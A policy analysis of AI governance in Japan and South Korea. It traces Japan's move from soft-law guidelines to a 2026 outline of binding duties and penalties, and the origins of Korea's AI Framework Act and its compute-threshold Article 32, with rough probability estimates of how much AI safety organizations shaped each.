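Japan was writing principles for AI before the EU had an AI strategy. When Japan hosted the G7 in 2016, its communications minister proposed eight principles for AI research, including safety and controllability (Yoshinaga, 2025, *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*). The minister was Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in 2025. Her former ministry published the principles in 2017 as guidelines for international discussion, adding collaboration between AI systems as a ninth.

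The idea that people should be able to control AI therefore belongs in Japan's baseline, although it later received less attention. The Cabinet Office's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI cover matters such as privacy, education and fair competition. Yoshinaga suggests reviving the idea of controllability as AI systems become more autonomous.

The economy ministry made the main case for soft law in a July 2021 report, concluding that AI governance should rely mostly on non-binding instruments, at least for the time being. In 2022 it published governance guidelines with tools and case studies to help companies apply the principles. Officials avoided detailed law because they saw AI as an answer to labor shortages, thought technology changed faster than legislation, and feared that strict rules would discourage innovation.

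In May 2023, when Japan again hosted the G7, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process. By December the G7 had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) calls the code the flagship document of the process. The code encourages developers to identify and reduce risks, adopt risk management policies and invest in security.

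The G7 left each country to decide whether to enforce the code by law. Japan chose guidelines, as the governing Liberal Democratic Party noted in its White Paper on AI strategy, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024). In April 2024 the government merged three earlier sets of guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, which also drew on the Hiroshima process. Japan and the EU thus shared many ideas about advanced AI, and the main difference was that companies in Japan could ignore them without breaking a law.

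Someone who read these documents in early 2023 would have expected Japan to issue more guidelines. They could reasonably have put a 90% chance on Japan still imposing no binding duties on developers of powerful models at the end of 2025.

### Why companies follow guidance

Japanese companies often follow guidelines because they have long relationships with the ministries that write them. A company that ignores a guideline could lose government support or provoke stricter rules, according to Yoshinaga. Ministries also invite leading companies onto the commissions that write the guidelines, and companies find it awkward to ignore guidelines they helped write.

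Public reputation matters too, because a backlash can get a product withdrawn without a new AI law. In 2024 a student released an app that claimed to identify autism from photographs, and a public backlash forced its removal, according to Transformer's *Japan’s unusual approach to AI policy*.

Companies also face binding laws for particular sectors. For example, high-speed algorithmic traders must register and manage their risks, and a victim of a deepfake may be able to sue for defamation. The government strengthens such laws when it sees a need. In April 2026 it proposed surcharges for businesses that repeatedly and seriously misuse personal data, as Jiji Press reported, although the same bill relaxed some consent rules to help AI developers.

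This account of why guidance works comes largely from people who support it. Yoshinaga helped draft business guidelines with the economy ministry, and her article describes companies' incentives to comply but doesn't measure how many do. The account also fits Japanese companies better than foreign ones. A bank in Tokyo will need its regulator's goodwill for decades, whereas a developer in California or Hangzhou has less to lose by ignoring a Japanese ministry. Yoshinaga thinks foreign companies could face restrictions or closer oversight too, but the most powerful models come mostly from companies without such ties to Japanese regulators.

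### What the AI Promotion Act lets the government do

The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 gave this system a legal basis. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters that includes every cabinet minister, with the prime minister as chair, and it requires a national Basic Plan for AI. The government can collect information, investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance or advice.

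Of the Act's 28 articles, only Article 7 is effectively addressed to companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Article 7 contains the duty to cooperate, which a Cabinet Office overview words more firmly than the Future of Privacy Forum does. The "name and shame" mechanism is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from Japanese news reports about how officials would probably use their powers.

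The Cabinet Office gave two reasons for the law in its summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*. The first was that Japan was falling behind. Private investment in AI in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, compared with $67 billion in the United States. Only 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. The second reason was public anxiety. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 77% of Japanese respondents said AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China. Only 13% thought existing rules made AI safe to use.

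Public opinion would therefore have allowed a stricter law. An observer who knew only the survey might have predicted one.

### The draft of February 2024

The best evidence that a stricter law was possible is a proposal made to the ruling party fifteen months before the Act passed. The party set up an AI project team in January 2023 under Masaaki Taira, a member of the lower house. Its first White Paper, in April 2023, recommended considering regulation. In February 2024, the newspaper Nikkei reported that the party would ask the government for a law that year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI (Sugiyama and Komiya, *Japan’s ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*).

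Five volunteers from the team's working group presented the draft on 16 February. They were a law professor, Naoto Ikegai, and four practicing lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura (殿村) and Atsushi Okada (岡田). Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024) explains that the draft was a private proposal by people close to the team and not yet party policy.

Under the draft, the government would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale or with certain purposes. 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024), in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, left open how to measure scale, though they mentioned the number of parameters and the amount of training data. A designated developer would have seven duties:

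- have its own staff and outsiders test models in especially risky areas
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased models from theft
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- tell users when content comes from AI
- publish what its models can and cannot do
- support research on risks to society

These duties came from the voluntary commitments that American AI companies had made to the White House in 2023, and the two lists were printed side by side. The draft left out only the eighth American commitment, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The American text on testing mentions biological and cyber risks, so the draft would have covered some of the severe risks that safety organizations worry about.

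The draft kept part of Japan's cooperative tradition. The law would state the duties in general terms, and companies or industry associations would write the detailed standards. The draft cited Japan's law on digital platforms and the EU's technical standards as models. But a developer would have to report regularly to the government or to a body such as Japan's AISI. After a breach or an incident, officials could demand further reports and inspect the developer's premises. The draft also provided for penalties, without setting amounts.

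The paper's main argument was that Japan risked being the only major economy without such rules. It described two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, an American company's model causes trouble in several countries. The company answers American and European regulators first because those regulators have legal powers, and Japan learns the details too late to limit the damage.

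Most of this argument for acting quickly rested on the EU's deal on the AI Act and President Biden's executive order, both only a few months old. Foreign law therefore explains the draft better than any domestic campaign does. If safety organizations helped to shape those decisions or the American commitments, they also had an indirect effect in Japan.

### From a party draft to a law without duties

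The Liberal Democratic Party adopted a more cautious version of the February draft in its April 2024 White Paper. The party said that guidelines should remain the basis of Japanese policy, but asked the government for a minimal legal framework for models with extremely large risks. It attached an outline of the draft and mentioned experts' warnings that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence.

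The idea then reached the government. In 2024, after the business guidelines came out, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) prepared a paper for its AI Strategy Council. The paper had a section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI and argued that suitable guardrails would help innovation. In July, a study group under the council started work on the details.

The duties were gone by February 2025, when the study group published its interim report after seven meetings, 15 hearings and a public consultation. It proposed a stronger central body, a national plan, guidelines based on the Hiroshima process, and government investigations. It relied on existing laws to address many specific risks. But it acknowledged that AI might help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and recommended that the government keep studying whether future risks required further rules.

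The people who wrote the draft had access to the government. The Cabinet Office's minutes of a joint meeting in December 2024, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), list Ikegai and Tonomura as members of the study group and Okada as a member of the council. Taira had become digital minister that October. The officials who left out the duties must have known about the proposal.

No public document seems to explain why they left them out. There are at least four possible reasons, and they could all have contributed.

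The government may have cared more about catching up in AI than about controlling a few foreign developers. This explanation has the most direct support, because the Cabinet Office put Japan's slow adoption first in its summary of the bill. But officials could have given that reason even if other things had also influenced them.

Events abroad may have weakened the argument that Japan would be left alone. Trump's revocation of Biden's order came too late to explain much, since the study group had held six of its seven meetings by 26 December. His election in November 2024 could have mattered more, because he had promised to repeal the order.

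Companies may also have objected. Between April 2023 and March 2024, Taira's team heard from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, and the study group's members included officers of two industry associations. Industry therefore had access to both groups, but that isn't evidence of what it asked for. This explanation would be much stronger if the record of the 15 hearings showed that companies opposed the proposed designations or penalties and that officials removed those proposals soon afterwards.

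Finally, the governing coalition lost its majority in the lower house in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes to pass a bill. Those votes were probably easier to win for a bill that imposed nothing on companies, though some opposition members might have welcomed stricter rules.

In February 2024, an informed observer might have put the chance of binding duties in the coming law at 30%. Soft law was still more likely, but the ruling party's support for binding duties had made them a serious possibility.

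### Safety organizations in Japan

Organized work on AI safety was small in Japan and started late. The clearest example of a Japanese safety organization is the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit that researchers founded in 2023. In March of that year, the Japanese company Araya and the London company Conjecture held a conference on AI alignment in Tokyo. By then the government had been issuing guidelines for years, so these groups can't be why Japan adopted soft law or wrote its early principles.

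The best record of access to politicians is the list of hearings in the April 2024 White Paper. Taira's team held 33 sessions in twelve months and consulted more than 80 experts. No AI safety non-profit appears on the list. The AI Governance Association is listed for a session five days after the draft was presented, but it is mainly a business group.

The team did hear from Yoshua Bengio, whom this report treats as an individual academic at that time. He spoke about government policy for advanced AI on 7 March 2024, alongside Yutaka Matsuo, the professor who chaired the AI Strategy Council and later the study group. The lawyers had presented their draft almost three weeks earlier, so Bengio's talk could not have caused it. He might have influenced the White Paper's sentence about losing control of AI, which came out five weeks after his talk, but that warning was available in many other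 places.

A list of one party's hearings doesn't include private meetings or written comments. ALIGN or a foreign organization may have advised a ministry, or responded to the consultations on the business guidelines and the interim report. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of what these groups asked for with what the government did. Such a comparison would start with the consultation responses.

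A rough substitute is to compare the Japanese texts with FLI's 2023 request to the EU for outside checks before release. Japan's February 2024 draft would have required some outside testing of the most powerful models, but the 2025 Act requires none. If any safety organization asked Japan for such checks, it did not get them in that law.

Japan's mild law fits two explanations, so it doesn't show what governments do when safety organizations are mostly absent. The government may have been determined to avoid penalties, so that no campaign would have changed the result. Or a campaign might have saved the February draft, but nobody ran one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a law without penalties was 95% under the first explanation and 90% under the second. Seeing such a law would then multiply the odds of the first explanation by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06, which is almost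 no evidence for it.

Organizations also choose where to work. Donors may have put little money into Japan because they expected its government to resist regulation, or because Brussels and Washington mattered more to AI developers. In that case, the lack of AI safety organizations in Japan would be partly a result of Japanese policy, not a cause of it.

Experts wrote the February draft, and the ruling party endorsed its main idea, without any visible campaign by safety organizations in Japan. A government therefore probably doesn't need such a campaign to consider binding rules for powerful models, though a campaign might still have helped turn the proposal into law.

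### The return to binding rules in 2026

When Japan finished its first Basic Plan in December 2025, its leaders were still thinking mostly about growth. On 19 December, Takaichi asked for a fuller plan by the following summer, with investment targets, institutional reforms, training and a data strategy, according to a Cabinet Office paper. That day her government also adopted non-binding guidelines under the AI Promotion Act on the proper development and use of AI.

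The tone changed in the spring, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model. In May, Takaichi called the search for software vulnerabilities a "race against time", as Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* reported. She was speaking to Taira, who now led the party's cybersecurity work and had brought her a proposal for stronger measures.

The government released a draft of the revised Basic Plan in June. The draft emphasized AI-enabled cyberattacks and was written with Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*. The cabinet approved the new plan on 14 July and promised to continuously review AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act. One Asia Lawyers concluded in August that the existing law was transitional.

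On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft of binding duties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). A week later the group had an outline that covered foreign companies and penalized only companies that disobey orders or refuse to report, according to the same outlet's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The government's AI strategy panel presented its outline of a bill on 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) cites the rise in AI-enabled cyberattacks as background and says the government apparently has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

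The outline has a good deal in common with the draft of 2024. The last column below relies mainly on Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which draws on several Japanese and foreign reports:

| | Draft of February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Designated developers of foundation models | Businesses in general, which must cooperate | Providers of high-performance AI with enough users in Japan to pose a risk |
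| Main safety duties | Testing, security and five others | None | Prevent help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats |
| Reports to the government | Regular, and on demand after incidents | On request, without penalty for refusal | After serious harm or a concrete risk of it, and on request |
| Inspections | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Penalties | For breaching duties or orders | None | For disobeying an order or refusing to report |

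The 2026 proposal is gentler in one respect, because it would punish a company only for breaching an order. The government would first recommend a correction, and would issue the order only if the company had no valid reason for ignoring the recommendation. Nikkei reported fines of up to 100 million yen, about $627,000, though the outline names no figure. The top fine would be about 30 times Korea's maximum but still small for a company the size of OpenAI.

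The outline also acknowledges the weakness in the soft-law system. Some AI providers had not cooperated with the government's investigations, according to Infobae. The lawyers had warned in 2024 that foreign developers might prioritize regulators with legal powers. The government still wants voluntary guidance as the general rule, with an exception only for the most powerful services. Japan may therefore be giving up soft law only where its usual incentives don't work.

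Mythos and the fear of cyberattacks most likely caused the change. Leaders emphasized growth in December but cyber threats by May, and the reported duties address people misusing AI rather than humans losing control of it. The party's AI subcommittee had also heard from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, according to *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), but he works for a company, so he belongs in the baseline.

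Safety organizations may have contributed from abroad. The outline refers to the incident-reporting deadlines in American state laws, which are usually 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California's law grew out of the bill that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored. If Japan adopts one of these deadlines, the Center could have influenced a detail of Japanese law without lobbying in Tokyo. Crediting the Center with Japan's decision to legislate would be much harder.

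The government plans to submit the bill to the 2027 ordinary Diet session, after a public consultation. If the chance that it does so is 85%, and about 95% of new Cabinet bills pass, as usual, the chance of binding rules in 2027 is about 0.85 × 0.95 = 81%.

This also changes how much a successful campaign in 2024 would have been worth. Suppose it had raised the February draft's chance of becoming law in 2025 by 10 percentage points, and that the duties would have lasted 20 years. If similar duties had only a 30% chance of coming in 2027 and would otherwise never come, the campaign would have added:

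0.10 × (0.30 × 2 + 0.70 × 20) ≈ 1.5 years of binding duties

With an 81% chance of similar duties in 2027, the figure is:

0.10 × (0.81 × 2 + 0.19 × 20) ≈ 0.5 years

By this calculation, a campaign that looked valuable in 2025, when the government had just passed a law without duties, would look about a third as valuable now. But the calculation treats the duties in the 2024 draft and the 2026 outline as equal, and they are not. News reports on the outline mention no requirement for outside testing. If the final bill also omits it, Japan will have lost that part of the 2024 draft altogether.

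## Would Korea have passed its framework act anyway?

Korea would almost certainly have passed a general AI law without the AI safety organizations. Its ministries had been planning rules for AI since 2016, both main parties sponsored bills, and there is no known record of a safety organization lobbying for any of them. It is less clear whether the law would have included Article 32, which puts safety duties on AI systems trained with very large amounts of computation. Safety organizations worry most about these systems, and nobody seems to have established who first proposed the article.

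### From a master plan to the first bill

In December 2016, a group of Korean ministries published a master plan that named an ethical and legal framework for AI and related technologies as one of its main tasks (Park, Cho and Lim 2024, *A Tough Balancing Act*). Ethics guidelines followed in 2018. The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of December 2019 focused largely on economic growth, but it also called for Korea to set standards for trustworthy AI in line with global norms.

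The government adopted those standards on 23 December 2020. They contain three principles and ten requirements, which Park and colleagues consider fairly conventional. Their stated aim was more unusual: to let industry regulate itself and avoid limiting research and growth. Park and colleagues call this approach "promote-first, regulate-later" and say Korean AI policy has followed it since.

That same month, the start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student. Iruda soon made hateful remarks about minorities. Scatter Lab had also trained it on private messages from users of another of its apps, without proper consent. Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda in January 2021. In April the privacy regulator fined the company about 103 million won under existing law, more than three times the highest fine in the later framework act.

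The affair became a standard example for Korean critics of AI. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, lists it first among the cases that worried civil society. In May 2021, 120 organizations demanded AI laws that would guarantee human rights, safety and democracy.

But Iruda can't be the reason Korea started working on an AI law, because the legislator Lee Sang-min had introduced the first bill in July 2020, five months before the chatbot came out. The affair more likely made privacy and discrimination harder to leave out of later bills.

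### Why the first attempt failed and the second succeeded

On 14 February 2023, a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee approved a text that combined several AI bills. Chang and colleagues say the minutes show little debate on the main issues. The text included a principle of "permit first, regulate later", under which companies could generally release AI products without prior approval and the government would regulate them afterwards if necessary.

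The full committee never passed that text. Nine AI bills expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, according to the law firm Lee & Ko's survey, *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*. Seven months later, the next Assembly passed a law that Chang and colleagues consider not much different from the 2023 text. A change in content therefore doesn't explain why the second attempt succeeded.

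Opposition from civil society may have helped stop the first attempt. Digital-rights groups asked the science committee not to take up the subcommittee's text. In August 2023, the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, recommended removing the "permit first" principle and adding safeguards against discrimination. The science ministry removed the principle before the Assembly's term ended, and argued that the coming Seoul summit was a reason to pass the bill quickly. The bill still failed, so the principle can't have been the only obstacle. The same committee also handles broadcasting, which the two main parties fought over for much of that term, and their dispute may have held up the AI bill.

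The new Assembly opened on 30 May 2024 for a four-year term. Within about a month, Jung Jeom-sik of the ruling People Power Party had introduced a bill that every member of his party signed. Chang and colleagues call it in effect the government's own proposal. The government needed votes from the opposition, which held a majority and also wanted a law. Of the 19 bills that the Assembly merged, five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024).

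The government also had a practical reason to hurry that it had lacked in 2023, because the act would give two new bodies a basis in statute. It launched a National AI Committee, chaired by the president, in September 2024 and planned to open its AI safety institute in November. The EU's AI Act had entered into force in August, which probably made a general AI law look more normal to Korean legislators.

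A popular explanation for the act is that companies wanted support and legal certainty. The Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market think tank, reported in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025) that companies welcomed reduced policy uncertainty and expected more government support. Shin & Kim likewise expected the act to remove regulatory uncertainty. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) appealed to these interests when it announced the vote, promising support for research, training data and AI data centers before it mentioned rules for high-impact and generative AI.

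These sources describe what companies thought after the law had passed, so they are only weak evidence of why it passed. Companies presumably wanted support and certainty in 2023 too, when the bill got stuck. Their wishes therefore better explain why the ministry and both parties kept trying than why the second attempt worked.

Certainty is a stronger reason for an AI law than support, because the government could already support AI under existing laws. Four civil society groups pointed out in a joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), that a law on "intelligent informatization" already let the government promote new technologies. The ministry had also budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025 without an AI law. But a ministry can't settle by itself what duties a later Assembly will impose.

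The martial-law crisis at most moved the vote slightly earlier or later. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The Assembly forced him to lift it within hours and impeached him on 14 December. The science committee had already approved the merged text in late November, so the crisis can't have shaped the act's content. On 26 December the Assembly passed the act as part of a package of "legislation for people's livelihood", without disagreement between the parties. Both had a reason to show that the Assembly was still working.

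An informed observer in June 2024 could have put the chance of Korea passing a general AI law by the end of 2026 at about 85%. The low pass rate for Korean bills is a poor guide because the ministry wanted this one. Removing the safety organizations' work in Seoul hardly changes that estimate, since there is no sign that the ministry or the parties depended on it.

The first bill's failure probably did change the law's content, however. A law passed in the spring of 2023 would have come before President Biden's executive order and the EU's deal on general-purpose AI, and might well have had no compute threshold. If the digital-rights groups helped to block that bill, they delayed the law by up to 22 months and, partly by accident, gave the government time to add Article 32, the rule on the most powerful systems.

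### What digital-rights groups asked for and got

The four groups behind the joint opinion were Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They sent it to the Assembly on 31 October 2024, when 11 bills were pending. The table compares their main requests with the act, mostly as Chang and colleagues describe it:

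| What the groups asked for | In the act? |
|---|---|
| No "permit first, regulate later" principle | Yes, the act omits it |
| A definition of AI compatible with the OECD's | Yes |
| Rights for people affected by AI | Partly: a definition, a principle that they should get explanations, and a way to complain, but no specific remedies |
| A list of prohibited uses | No |
| Compulsory human rights impact assessments | No, companies must only "make efforts" |
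| Penalties for breaking the duties on high-risk AI | Partly: only for disobeying an order to comply |
| Safety duties on general-purpose AI above a set threshold | Mostly, in Article 32 |
| Disclosure of training data by developers of general-purpose AI | No |
| An independent regulator | No, the science ministry is in charge |

The best evidence of influence concerns the "permit first" principle. According to Chang and colleagues, the ministry told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views". Officials have a reason to play down such concessions when talking to companies, so the admission is fairly credible, even though the groups reporting it benefit from it. The principle also did not disappear by itself, since two of the 11 bills of 2024 still contained it.

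The human rights commission had objected to the same principle, so we can't divide the credit between the commission and the groups. Chang and colleagues say the Assembly "completely ignored" the commission. That seems too strong, because the final act omits the principle and includes a weak version of the impact assessments the commission wanted. But legislators may have made both changes to satisfy the groups, or for their own reasons.

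It is less clear how much the omission matters. The principle would have given companies an argument against later restrictions, but they can still release most AI products without asking permission.

The groups may also have had some effect on enforcement. They had complained in their opinion on the bills that none of the 11 penalized a company for neglecting its duties on high-risk AI. About four weeks later, the committee's text let the science minister investigate violations and order companies to correct them, with a fine for companies that disobeyed. The timing is consistent with the groups' influence, but eight more bills had been added to the original 11 by then, and one of them may have supplied the idea. The committee's staff could also have noticed that duties without a sanction would be hard to enforce.

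The groups did not get the requests that would have cost companies the most. The government argued against prohibitions, saying that only the EU had them and that they could hold back the industry. Only one of the 11 bills, by Kwon Chil-seung of the opposition, would have banned any uses of AI, and it let the government decide which ones. Only Hwang Hee's bill, also from the opposition, gave users a right to object to high-risk AI or refuse it. The final act includes neither a ban nor this right.

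A request from inside the government was more successful. The act doesn't apply to AI used for defense or national security, an exemption that Chang and colleagues say the National Intelligence Service asked for. The groups regard it as one of the act's worst features, particularly because the military had just taken part in the attempt to impose martial law.

The groups also wrote a bill. They could not get it introduced in the ordinary way, so the legislator Kim Nam-geun presented it as a petition on 3 December 2024. The committee had already approved the text of the 2024 act by then, so the petition can't have influenced it. The petition was mainly meant as a basis for later amendments.

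On this evidence, Korean digital-rights groups had a modest effect on the act's content. This does not count as an effect of AI safety organizations, because Jinbonet and its allies would probably have defeated the "permit first" principle without them.

### Who first proposed Article 32?

Article 32 requires companies with AI systems above the compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life cycle, to run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science minister.

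The first two duties already appear in Jung Jeom-sik's bill. Lee & Ko single it out among the 11 bills pending in late October 2024 because it placed these duties on providers of generative AI whose training computation exceeded a threshold the government would set by decree. According to the four groups' comparison, too, no other bill on the list had such a safety duty. The closest was a bill by Kim Woo-young of the opposition, which would have made companies with high-risk general-purpose models report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity.

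Jung's bill is therefore the earliest Korean bill known to contain the core of Article 32. Lee & Ko mention no requirement in the bill to submit results to the minister. Article 32's requirement to do so could have come from Kim's bill, one of the eight later bills or the committee.

Because Jung's bill was in effect the government's, somebody in the science ministry probably wrote or at least approved the clause. No public document seems to show who that was or whose advice they followed. The most helpful documents would be the revised text that the ministry prepared before the 21st Assembly ended and the committee staff's review report on Jung's bill. If the ministry had a compute threshold in a draft from before 30 October 2023, when Biden signed his executive order, the order was not the source. If the threshold first appeared in 2024, the order and the EU's AI Act would be the obvious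 models, and the review report might name one of them.

The digital-rights groups' opinion of October 2024 can't have caused the clause, because Jung had introduced his bill by the start of July. But it may have helped widen the clause. The groups wanted the duty to cover general-purpose AI instead of only generative AI, since companies can also use general-purpose models for predictions and decisions. The final article covers AI systems in general. However, the committee was also adopting the OECD's definition of an AI system and may have changed the wording to match. The practical difference is small for now, because nearly all the systems trained with the most computation are generative.

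These groups cared about more than privacy and discrimination. The day before the Seoul summit, Minbyun's digital information committee (2024) and other groups published a joint statement welcoming discussion of AI's dangers and calling for firm international rules to protect people's safety and rights. The four groups later supported creating an AI safety institute. A duty to manage the risks of very large systems thus had some domestic support that did not depend on AI safety organizations.

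The wording of Article 32 gives little reason to suspect a safety organization wrote it. It doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, and it doesn't require outside testing. A text based on a proposal like FLI's in Europe would probably contain at least one of these. A ministry that wanted a light version of foreign rules could easily have written Article 32 on its own.

An indirect effect is more plausible. Legislators could have left the most powerful systems to the general duties on high-impact AI, and without foreign examples they might never have thought of counting training computation. Suppose that the chance of a Korean compute threshold was 60% once the United States and the EU had used one, and would have been 10% if neither had. Suppose also that the safety organizations raised the chance of such foreign examples by 15 percentage points. Their indirect effect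 on the Korean clause would be:

0.15 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 7.5 percentage points

All three inputs are guesses, and the 15-point figure is the weakest because companies also supported compute thresholds in the United States. The direct effect in Seoul was probably close to zero. Evidence of an unrecorded meeting between ministry officials and a safety researcher, or of a submission to the ministry from early 2024, could change that estimate.

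### Did any model meet the threshold?

The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the American figure. Computation alone is not enough to bring a system under Article 32, because the decree also considers how advanced the system's technology is and how widely and seriously its risks could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

In January 2026 the government believed that no existing model met the criteria, but xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, probably met the one for computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train it. Companies rarely publish such figures, and the estimate could be far off, but it would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the Korean threshold.

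The further criteria may explain the government's view. They give the ministry a good deal of discretion, because an official could accept that a model exceeds 10^26 operations and still conclude that its risks are not broad or serious enough. In the EU, by contrast, the provider has to argue that its model is an exception. If the Korean ministry has to establish a serious risk before the duties apply, a company has little reason to look for one itself.

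The ministry may also not have known how much computation foreign companies had used. The act requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea, who must help submit the results of their safety measures. But a company that thinks Article 32 doesn't apply to it has no results to submit.

Korea's older Framework Act on Intelligence Informatization lets the science minister set minimum safety measures for technologies such as AI, including measures for an emergency shutdown. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the minister had announced any such measures by early 2025. Anyone who took that power as evidence of how Korea would regulate dangerous AI would have expected too much.

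Whoever proposed Article 32 therefore changed Korean law, but may not have affected what any company did in early 2026. The article could matter more as developers use more computation, because more models will exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations unless the government raises it. The government can do that by decree, without a vote in the Assembly.

### Was Korea first?

Korea's safety rules for high-performance AI took effect after the EU's and California's, although Korean officials presented them as the first in the world. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since 2 August 2025, almost six months before the Korean act took effect on 22 January 2026. California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026.

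Neither Korea nor the EU's AI Office could fine anyone in January 2026, so the AI Office's lack of fining powers at that time does not support the claim. Korea's ministry had promised a grace period of at least a year, which makes 22 January 2027 the earliest possible date for a Korean fine. That is more than five months after the AI Office gained the power to fine providers of GPAI models.

Narrower versions of the claim are better supported. Korea's duties on sensitive uses such as hiring and lending took effect before the EU's, which the Digital Omnibus has since delayed to December 2027. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls Korea the first country to combine a national AI strategy, support for industry and regulation in a single law. Korean authors often claimed less than the officials did. Shin & Kim and the Center for Free Enterprise, for example, both described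 Korea as the second to pass a general AI law, after the EU.

The claim is relevant to the baseline because governments like to be first. If Korean officials hurried to overtake the EU, the EU's timetable affected the timing of the Korean act. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the vote in December 2024, when the EU had already passed its own act. The wish to be first may have had more influence on the decision to keep the starting date of January 2026 while some companies were still asking for changes to the decree.

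### Criticism from both sides

Industry groups and digital-rights groups both disliked the act, partly for the same reason. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, complained in October 2025 that the law and the draft decree used the term "AI business operator" too broadly. It wanted them to clearly separate developers, who build AI systems, from deployers, who use them to offer a service, and to define a "user" as the person who finally receives the product.

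The four groups had raised almost the same problem a year earlier. Their example was a hospital that uses another company's AI to diagnose patients. Most of the bills did not make clear whether the hospital was a business with duties or a user with protections. The act does distinguish companies that develop AI from companies that use it in their products, but CCIA evidently found the distinction unclear.

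The two sides wanted clarity about roles for different reasons. CCIA represents companies that could face duties for what their customers do with an AI system. The digital-rights groups wanted to know whom an injured patient could hold responsible. A decree that defined the roles could therefore satisfy both sides on that point but leave them disagreeing about how heavy the duties should be.

They disagreed sharply on that question. ITIF argued that the act's "blunt regulatory mandates" threatened the benefits of one law for everything. The Center for Free Enterprise described companies that feared the government would apply the vague category of high-impact AI too widely. Chang and colleagues thought the category was too narrow, because it did not clearly cover emotion recognition, decisions by courts, or AI that could influence elections.

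The ministry's grace period mostly addressed the companies' concerns. Digital-rights groups had wanted stronger penalties, but the ministry would impose no fines for at least the first year. Companies still have legal duties during that time, and some may comply to protect their reputation or prepare for later enforcement. After the grace period, the minister's power to order a company to stop a violation could matter more than the small fines, if the ministry is willing to use it against a popular product.

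The Assembly amended the act before it took effect. The original version, dated 21 January 2025, set up the National AI Committee (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025). The amended version, dated 20 January 2026, replaced the committee with a Presidential Council on National AI Strategy (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Yoon had lost office in April 2025, and his successor, Lee Jae-myung, had made AI a central part of his economic policy. The amendment gave Lee's council a legal basis, much as the original act had done for Yoon's committee.
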